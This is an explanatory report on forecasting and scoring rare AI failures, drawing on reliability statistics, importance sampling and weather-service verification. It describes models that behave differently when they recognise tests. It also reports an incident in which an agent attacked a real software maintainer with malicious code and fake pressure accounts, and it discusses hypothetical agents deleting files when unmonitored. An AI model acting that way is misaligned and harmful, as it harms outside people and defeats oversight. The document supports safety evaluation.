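Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior but can often justify part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors consider every prior that fits such a statement and use the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, so they cannot improve the result by choosing a favourable prior.

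Suppose a developer needs to show that a failure is rarer than *b*, and is already confident, with probability θ, that its rate is no higher than *g*, a smaller number. After *n* tests without a failure, the least favourable prior has a probability of θ at exactly *g* and the rest just above *b*. The developer can then claim the following confidence that the rate is below *b*:

θe^(−ng) ÷ [θe^(−ng) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)]

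If *b* is one in a million, *g* is one in ten million and θ is 90 per cent, the developer needs about 830,000 tests without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence, compared with three million by the rule of three. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. But the saving comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify. If θ is 95 per cent, the developer needs no tests, and if it is only 50 per cent, the developer needs about 3.3 million.

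For some simple software, an assessor can assign a substantial probability to there being no faults, which supports much stronger claims about the distant future. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving cars because their software relies on imperfect machine learning, and faultlessness is no more plausible for a chatbot.

A more practical use of these methods is to plan a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company puts a few vehicles on the road and expands the fleet as they accumulate safe operation. Smaller expansions are more likely to pass without a failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has completed a million uses without a failure has only an even chance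 of completing the next million without one, but a 91 per cent chance of completing the next 100,000. Small steps also limit the number of people exposed at each stage, though they don't help much if one failure could harm everyone.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures may still show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast the worst cases among far more queries than they tested:

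1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind people will send.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of one in a million even if nobody has ever seen it produce the behaviour.
3. Turn each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
4. For each of the ten highest scores, work out the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
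5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
6. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as one query in 100,000, and turn the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough.

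On such a line, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If that continues, one query in 10,000 will reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (one in 460), and one in 100,000 will reach about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (one in 60). A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about once in 60 attempts.

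To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The geometric mean error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

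Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes very wrong, and a developer may not know whether a new forecast is one of the accurate ones.

The method did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a fixed level of danger. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor in the thousands. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance that at least one query would produce the behaviour, their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

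Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50 per cent. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its behaviour.

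In all these experiments, the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and both sets of queries came from the same source. A popular chatbot answers billions of queries, and some users deliberately search for ones that make it fail.

### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

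The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, which may not hold. If dangerous scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast will be too low, and if they become rare more quickly, it will be too high. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, fitting the line to only ten scores leaves considerable random error in the forecast.

The other assumption is that the test contains the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum show how this assumption can fail, using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. If scores on ordinary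 prompts also carry little information about the attacks, fitting the line differently will not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that represented real use. They used the small set to forecast the worst scores in the larger one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

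A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run of the password game without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. In the main experiments, the researchers blocked each adjustment that would have raised an input's risk score.

This training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps, so the error itself fell by factors of roughly 8 and 4. It also made the models safer. But in the maze, ordinary training for better performance cut the squared error by a factor of 15, so training for predictability gave no advantage until the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically. On the toxic WildChat messages, a gentler version of the predictability training cut the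 squared error by a factor of 3.2.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of input in its training data. The training set also has to be large enough to contain the rare inputs. A developer could use this method to make known kinds of attack more predictable, but not kinds that nobody has thought of.

### Making rare failures common

Developers can also estimate a rare probability by making the failure common and then correcting for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. As an invented example, suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain request but has two possible harmful replies, A and B. The developer makes an altered copy of the model that gives these replies much more often:

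| Reply | Probability in the real model | Probability in the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – |
| Harmful reply A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |

The weight is the real probability divided by the altered one. In 1,000 replies from the altered model, the developer would expect about 300 of A and 200 of B. The estimate for the real model is:

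(300 × 0.0003 + 200 × 0.00005) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct total, one in 10,000. If the developer had taken 1,000 replies from the real model, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harmful reply. The developer can do the calculation without knowing the total in advance, because a language model assigns a probability to any reply it is given.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created altered versions of a model by shifting the numbers inside it, as it wrote, in a direction associated with harmful replies. They could then estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling.

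Their results also show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The risk also depended on wording. For Microsoft's Phi-4, they estimated that one question about spreading xenophobia had about a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, but that a rewording with much the same meaning had a 19 per cent chance. To forecast harm in ordinary use, a developer would therefore have to combine these estimates with data on what people ask and how they phrase it.

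Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the real one. In the example, suppose the altered model gave reply A only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 would almost always contain only reply B, and the estimate would be about one in 100,000, ten times too low. If reply A appeared once, its weight would be 9 and the estimate would jump to about 0.9 per cent, 90 times too high.

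Reichherzer and colleagues found errors like these when they estimated how often a model would write insecure code. In one case, none of the real model's failures appeared among those of the altered model, and importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low. They recommend combining amplification with extrapolation. They partly or more than fully reverse the effect of a model's safety training, measure how quickly failures become more common, and extend the trend back to the trained model. The result was within a factor of three of a direct count in 37 of 41 cases, but one estimate was about eight times too low. All the cases involved short pieces of code and a single model with 8 billion parameters.

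Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny language models and asked how often random text would lead the model to produce a particular next token. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the researchers checked its estimate against about 4.3 billion runs. They judged the estimates with a proper score:

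p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here *p* is the true probability and *q* is the estimate. The score depends only on their ratio, so it treats a tenfold error the same at one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. The penalty is larger for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Wu and Hilton concentrated on inputs likely to produce the token, then weighted the results to correct for this. Another approach used ordinary inputs to learn how the model's internal activity varies, and extrapolated from that. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the best version of this second approach treats two parts of the internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated,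 which can bias the estimate.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in this second approach, because importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that cause the failure. Finding them may be impossible if the model has a hidden trigger as hard to guess as a good password. Their experiments also involve single tokens, whereas a disaster caused by an agent would probably take many steps.

These methods can also reveal differences between models when failures are less rare but accuracy scores are nearly identical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling to compare models that were all more than 99.9 per cent accurate on simple tasks, and found that their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

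### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasts of disasters after a disaster, and ask who saw it coming. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this rewards the wrong forecasters. Suppose a serious AI incident happens in 10 of 1,000 weeks. One forecaster gives a probability of 1 per cent every week and another gives 90 per cent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

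| Weeks counted | Forecasts of 1% | Forecasts of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 with an incident | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| All 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.802 |

Anyone who judges forecasters only on the incidents that occurred will prefer one who constantly warns of failure, even though such warnings are useless. A careful forecaster then has to choose between giving honest forecasts and looking good when an incident occurs.

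Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If an incident counts *w* times as much as a quiet week, and the forecaster believes its probability is *q*, the report with the best expected Brier score is:

wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If the weight is 100, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 per cent does best to report about 50 per cent. The severity weights suggested earlier don't have this effect, because a developer fixes them for each behaviour beforehand and applies them whether or not the behaviour occurs.

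*Threshold-weighted scores* offer a better way to concentrate on extremes. They count every outcome but give more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns high values. For a forecast of a rate, the developer can add a weight to the CRPS:

∫ w(x)[F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

If w(x) is 1 for rates above 5 per 100,000 and 0 below, only the forecast's probabilities for rates above 5 affect the score. The earlier forecast gave a 25 per cent chance to a rate of 2, 50 per cent to 4 and 25 per cent to 6. In a month when the rate is 4, it scores 0.06, slightly worse than the 0 for a forecaster who was certain of 4. When the rate is 9, it scores 3.56, better than the certain forecaster's 4. The score remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold, not on the observed rate.

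However, no weighting can make up for a record without disasters, because the forecaster who called them impossible will have the best score.

### Learning from small earthquakes

Seismologists also have to forecast disasters that may not happen for a century. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs testing centres that compare their forecasts. Scientists submit a forecast, or a program that produces one, and cannot change it afterwards. The forecast gives the number of earthquakes expected in each small area and magnitude range. The centre then compares it with an agreed earthquake catalogue, using tests fixed beforehand.

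An early experiment of this kind scored forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in California from 2006 to 2010. There were 31 such earthquakes. There would have been almost nothing to score if the experiment had counted only great earthquakes. One of the most successful forecasts was based on the locations of much smaller earthquakes, down to magnitude 2.

Small earthquakes help predict how often large ones occur, partly because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter law. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a given period should have about 100 of magnitude 5 or more, 10 of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. The ratio varies somewhat between regions. If it were 8 instead of 10, the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more would be about 2,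 and if it were 12.6, the expected number would be about 0.5.

Nobody has established a comparable law for AI failures. The closest work is *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), in which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate how often a model's replies exceed increasing levels of severity. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe replies, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they kept the worst tenth each time, three rounds would reach the worst one in 1,000. The probabilities varied considerably between models and between ways of generating the prompts, which is some evidence against a general law. They also measured severity only by a reply's length or repetitiveness, and they warn that their artificial prompts don't show how often such replies would occur in ordinary use.

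Such a law may not hold across all AI failures. Rock slipping along a fault causes both small and large earthquakes, whereas an invented reference and an attack on a computer network have little in common. A law is more plausible within one kind of failure. The developer of a coding agent could count the sessions in which the agent wrongly deleted at least one file, at least 10 and at least 100. If each count were about a fifth of the one before, the developer could forecast how often the agent would delete at least 1,000, register the forecast and score it on the next version. The pattern could still break down for the largest losses. An agent that gained access to the backups might delete everything at once, and the developer could not have forecast this from the smaller incidents.

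## When forecasters or models adapt to the test

Most of the theory of scoring assumes that nobody involved can influence the event being forecast. This is a safe assumption for weather, because forecasting rain doesn't make rain more likely, but not for AI. A developer who forecasts a model's behaviour also trains the model, decides whether to release it and may repair it because of the forecast. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and users can change what they ask it to do.

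### Hedging

Meteorologists call it *hedging* when forecasters publish something other than what they believe. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* quotes two statements from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein, one that meteorologists should not hedge and another that meteorologists whose forecasts are scored can be expected to hedge, and should, to get the best score. Both statements are reasonable only if the score gives forecasters no reason to hedge.

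Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, discusses three properties of scores that are supposed to discourage hedging. The first is propriety, which rewards honest probabilities. The second is consistency, which applies to single-number forecasts and means that the score matches the instruction given to the forecaster, as squared error matches "forecast the mean". The third is equitability, which gives all unskilled forecasts the same expected score.

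Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no probability score that averages over separate forecasts can be both strictly proper and equitable. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days and a forecaster knows nothing else. Under a strictly proper score, the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 20 per cent every day, and a worse one by saying 50 per cent every day. An equitable score would rate the two forecasts equally, because neither takes any skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important. For AI, losing equitability does little harm, since a developer with no insight into a model ought to fall back on the base rate.

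They also point out that a skill score can be improper even if the underlying score is proper. This happens when the baseline is the base rate of the same sample the forecaster is predicting, although the effect disappears in large samples. Using the previous model's rate avoids the problem because that rate is fixed before the outcomes are known.

### An extra penalty for underestimates

If a regulator penalises underestimates of a danger more heavily than overestimates, developers have a reason to exaggerate, as Chan pointed out. Suppose underestimates cost five times as much under a squared score. If the developer believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is:

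5q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is lowest when a developer who believes the probability is q reports p = 5q ÷ (1 + 4q). A developer who believes the probability is 10 per cent therefore does best by reporting 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 36 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.32 for this report and 0.41 for an honest one.

The regulator could work backwards from 36 to 10 per cent, but only if the developer had exaggerated by exactly the right amount. It is simpler to collect honest probabilities with a proper score and be cautious when deciding. If failing to act is five times as bad as acting needlessly, the regulator should act whenever the honest probability is above one in six, so it would not act at 10 per cent. If it applied the same threshold to the reported 36 per cent, it would count that difference twice and act when it shouldn't.

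A regulator that wants a cautious figure can ask for one by using a score that penalises errors in one direction more heavily. Gneiting explains that weighting squared error this way rewards reporting an expectile, while doing the same to absolute error rewards reporting a quantile. If the score uses absolute error and penalises underestimates of a rate 19 times as heavily as overestimates, the developer does best by reporting the rate that it thinks the true rate has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

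Even a proper score may not keep a developer honest if it has a lot to gain from a false forecast. Suppose a developer must pay £1 million multiplied by its Brier score. If it believes the probability of failure is 10 per cent but reports 1 per cent, its expected payment rises by only £8,100, a small price if the lower figure lets it release a profitable model. Economic forecasters at a bank or a finance ministry can have similar conflicts of interest, while a public weather service has less to gain from misreporting.

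### Choosing what gets scored

A developer can also get a good Brier score by choosing to forecast misbehaviour that its model almost never shows. The remedy is for someone else to choose the behaviours, preferably the same ones for every developer, and to compare each forecast with a baseline.

Selective reporting can make a developer with no insight look skilled. If the developer makes 20 forecasts, each with an even chance of beating the baseline, about ten will succeed, and the developer can publish only those. To prevent this, a public registry should list every forecast beforehand and give a fixed poor score to any whose outcome the developer fails to publish.

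Even if the developer sets a definition beforehand, people may disagree about a term such as "serious harm". Two outside reviewers could apply the definition to 100 old cases before the forecast is registered, and the developer could rewrite it if the reviewers often disagree. Someone independent should settle any later disputes.

Late revisions raise a different problem, because they are often useful. A developer who revises a February forecast on the 27th has already seen most of the month, so the new forecast should be more accurate. The registry can keep every version with its date and score early and late forecasts separately, as meteorologists do with forecasts made one and two days ahead. The version available when the company decided on release should count as the main forecast. Weather services have fewer opportunities to use these tricks because they forecast the same events at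 the same places every day.

### Forecasts that prevent their own outcomes

Suppose a company withholds every model for which it forecasts more than 50 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. A model with a forecast of 80 is never released, so nobody learns whether its rate in public use would have been 80 or 8. The company's forecasts could be far too high for the models it withholds, and it could still have an excellent forecasting record, because only released models are counted.

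Repairs cause the opposite difficulty. If a forecast of 40 per 100,000 leads engineers to fix a fault, and the rate then turns out to be 5, the forecast appears too high by a factor of eight, even though it may have been right about the unrepaired model.

Forecasts that influence what they predict are called *performative*. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that keeps Covid cases low by imposing social distancing in response to a forecast that cases will rise. They call a performative forecast correct if it matches the outcome that follows from publishing it. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. If the government imposes distancing when, and only when, the forecast probability of a surge is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents a surge that would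 otherwise happen, then any forecast above 50 per cent guarantees that there will be no surge, and any other forecast guarantees one.

Economists were discussing this problem by 1954. A gloomy economic forecast, for example, can change what investors do. Weather forecasters face the problem only when they forecast the effects of weather. A flood warning can reduce the number of people who drown, but it doesn't change the rainfall.

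One solution is to make a separate forecast for each possible action. The developer might forecast 40 cases per 100,000 if it releases the model as it is, and 5 if it first repairs the fault. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action the developer takes. It would fail if, for example, publishing the forecast encouraged people to try to trigger the fault.

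#### Why proper scores can fail

Only one of the actions will happen, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. Boeken and colleagues use a small example, adapted from earlier work, to show how a forecaster can exploit this. Here the two options are versions of an agent, and a manager will release whichever is forecast to be more likely to complete a task. The true chances are 50 per cent for version A and 25 per cent for version B.

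| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Version released | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying about A, the better version. The lie leads the manager to release the worse version, whose results are easier to predict. Because A is never released, nobody checks the false forecast.

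Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. If forecasts can influence the choice of action without restriction, no ordinary scoring rule can always reward correct forecasts, except useless rules that give every forecast the same score.

The first of their two solutions is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result of the decision, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the forecaster gets 1 point when the released version succeeds, plus a fifth of (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster can expect 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 points, and the liar only about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The largest possible bonus, here 0.2, must be smaller than the difference between the options' chances of success, here 0.25. This works only if the forecaster shares in both the benefits and the harms of the decision. A developer that profits from a release while other people suffer the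 accidents doesn't, unless it is liable for them.

The other way is to remove the part of the score that depends on how hard the event is to predict. If the event happens in a share *r* of *n* cases under the chosen action, and the forecast was *f*, the penalty is:

(r − f)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1)

For a correct forecast this averages zero, however unpredictable the event is. In the example, both forecasters would now average zero, so the one who lies gains nothing but isn't penalised either. To penalise the lie, the manager must sometimes use version A despite its low forecast. Boeken and colleagues discuss a related method that divides each score by the chance that its action was chosen. If version A had a 1 per cent chance of release, its score would be multiplied by 100.

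A company can't responsibly decide at random whether to release a model it thinks is dangerous. But it could run the withheld model on past conversations and compare the results with the forecast. This would test the forecast only under simulated conditions, but it would leave fewer gaps in the record.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the model will behave much the same in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 replies when it recognises a test and in 100 otherwise. It recognises 90 per cent of tests, and mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary conversations for tests. The rates per 100,000 replies are:

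- in tests: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9
- in use: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.05

The forecast would be too low by a factor of nearly nine, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in it. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because storms behave the same whether or not a rain gauge is nearby. A closer comparison is a bank that makes its accounts look better shortly before a reporting date.

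Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which open models' answers to benchmark questions changed little when the models said they were being tested, and another in which saying so made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so developers cannot apply a standard correction.

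The developer also cannot rely on counting how often a model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites British government tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. From the first model to the second, the share of evaluations that the model identified when the testers asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent, while the share in which it mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

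Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods. None worked reliably, even though the model recognised tests by obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside organisation that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

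### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the opposite problem, when a model treated real people as part of a test. AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

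In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says these actions caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the episode without internet access and edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

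When the investigators asked Mythos 5 directly, with about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A developer who used these answers to forecast its conduct would have been badly wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

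The newer Claude models seem to have improved rapidly, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising such tests. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attempt were independent, the rule of three would put its rate of attempts below about 1 per cent, but that is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

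Simulations can also produce more misbehaviour than real use would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might have been more careful if it had thought the results were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models can be wrong about this.

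*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four further examples from Anthropic's own tests. Evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

### A perfect record before a failure

A model that misbehaves only in certain circumstances can have a perfect record until those circumstances arise. For example, a coding agent might delete a company's files only if it has access to the backups and no monitor is running. For a year, no customer gives it that access. Each month the developer forecasts almost no deletions and gets an excellent score, while a critic who forecasts a higher rate gets a worse one. Once customers let the agent manage their backups, it could start deleting files when no monitor is running,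 despite the developer's excellent scores.

Enough random testing would eventually reveal an ordinary rare failure, but a billion more sessions without access to backups would provide no direct evidence about sessions with that access. An ordinary fault that depends on the same permission would produce the same record as an agent waiting for an opportunity.

In a milder example from AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in 500 runs, but its reasoning for not going ahead was mainly about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. A forecast based on those runs could fail once somebody removed the obstacles.

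Developers can reduce the risk by testing with realistic inputs. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked much less like tests to GPT-5.2 than the company's conventional tests did. Developers can also try to change what the model recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. It is harder to know whether this works on a model whose hidden behaviour nobody planted. Training a model against the same graders that later verify it could make matters worse by teaching it to satisfy the graders.

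The forecast should therefore list the permissions and safeguards it covers. If customers give the agent access to their backups, the old record should not count as evidence that this new use is safe.

### Attackers and users who change their inputs

Users can make a forecast wrong by changing the mix of tasks they give the model, even if the model stays the same. The coding agent in the earlier example failed in 30 per cent of database changes but only 2 per cent of small edits. If database changes replaced some small edits and grew from 5 to 15 per cent of sessions, the overall failure rate would rise from 4.6 to 7.4 per cent. Separate forecasts for each kind of task could still be right, so the developer should publish those too and record how the mix of tasks changes.

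Attackers are harder to allow for because they look for the inputs on which the model does worst. Suppose an agent normally makes 4 unauthorised deletions per 100,000 sessions, and somebody publishes a prompt that causes a deletion in half the sessions that use it. If one session in 10,000 uses the prompt, it adds 5 deletions per 100,000 sessions and more than doubles the rate. When the developer blocks the prompt, attackers may find another, so last month's rate is a poor guide to next month's.

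Attackers can also keep trying. A prompt that works only 1 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts, so a low failure rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

Economic forecasters have a similar difficulty when taxpayers rearrange their affairs to avoid a new tax. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because nobody searches for atmospheric conditions that will make their forecasts fail.

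A developer could instead forecast how much effort an attack will take. For example, it might give an 80 per cent probability that ten skilled testers will need more than 200 hours in total to find a prompt that makes the agent delete protected files in most attempts. An outside team could then try, and its result could be used to score the forecast without waiting for a real attacker to succeed. The forecast would apply only to testers with similar skills and tools, and attackers with better AI models might need much less time.

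## How weather services organise verification and admitted AI models

A developer that forecasts its own model's behaviour and then grades those forecasts has many ways to make them look more accurate than they are. Weather services do too, since most of them score their own forecasts. They have made this harder by agreeing on common scoring rules, exchanging scores and checking forecasts against measurements from balloons, buoys and ground stations. In 2025 one of the leading centres relied on the same methods to accept a forecasting system that had learned from past weather instead of following the equations of physics.

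### Common rules for national centres

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets out how forecasting centres should score their computer models. The rules fix details that could change the scores, such as the grid on which a centre compares its forecasts with the weather that followed. According to WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), the rules are meant to give forecasters consistent information and help centres compare and improve their models.

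Each centre issues its own forecasts, calculates its own scores and sends them to a lead centre, which compares them. WMO gave this job to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 2011, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*. ECMWF's own forecasts are among those compared. The scheme exists to help centres improve, so the main consequence for a centre whose scores fall is that other centres overtake it.

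The score also depends on what the centre treats as the outcome. An *analysis* is a centre's best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, made by combining observations with a recent short forecast. It covers places without instruments, but each centre makes its own, so its forecasts and its analysis may share faults. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of outcome can change the ranking. When centres checked tropical wind forecasts against their own analyses, ECMWF did not have the lowest error two days ahead at a height of about 1.5 kilometres. Smoother analyses and forecasts can lower the error without being more accurate. ECMWF had the smallest overall error against observations, where smoothness helps less. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it grades a model's outputs with a closely related model.

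The arrangement for ocean waves is stricter. ECMWF collects the forecasts themselves from other centres and checks them all against buoy measurements. This prevents other centres from miscalculating their own scores, but ECMWF still scores its own forecasts.

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises on methods but does not issue forecasts or rank those who do. In its free guide to scoring, the group describes comparing forecasts and observations side by side by eye as one of the oldest and best methods, but warns that such judgements are subjective and prone to bias. This method later proved useful for checking AI models.

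### ECMWF's headline scores and scorecards

ECMWF and its member states have agreed on headline scores, which ECMWF reports every year. One is the share of its temperature forecasts with a large error (a CRPS above 5°C), which has fallen from about 7 to 3 per cent in 20 years. Another is the error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead, which has fallen to just under 150 kilometres.

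A score can also improve because the weather was easier to predict. ECMWF therefore makes a second set of forecasts with ERA5, an older system that it does not upgrade, and compares them with those from its main model. The cyclone figure was a record low, but the gap between the two systems had hardly changed for several years, so Haiden and colleagues attribute part of the record to an easier season. An AI developer could likewise run an old model on this month's requests. If the old model also misbehaves less than before, the requests have probably changed.

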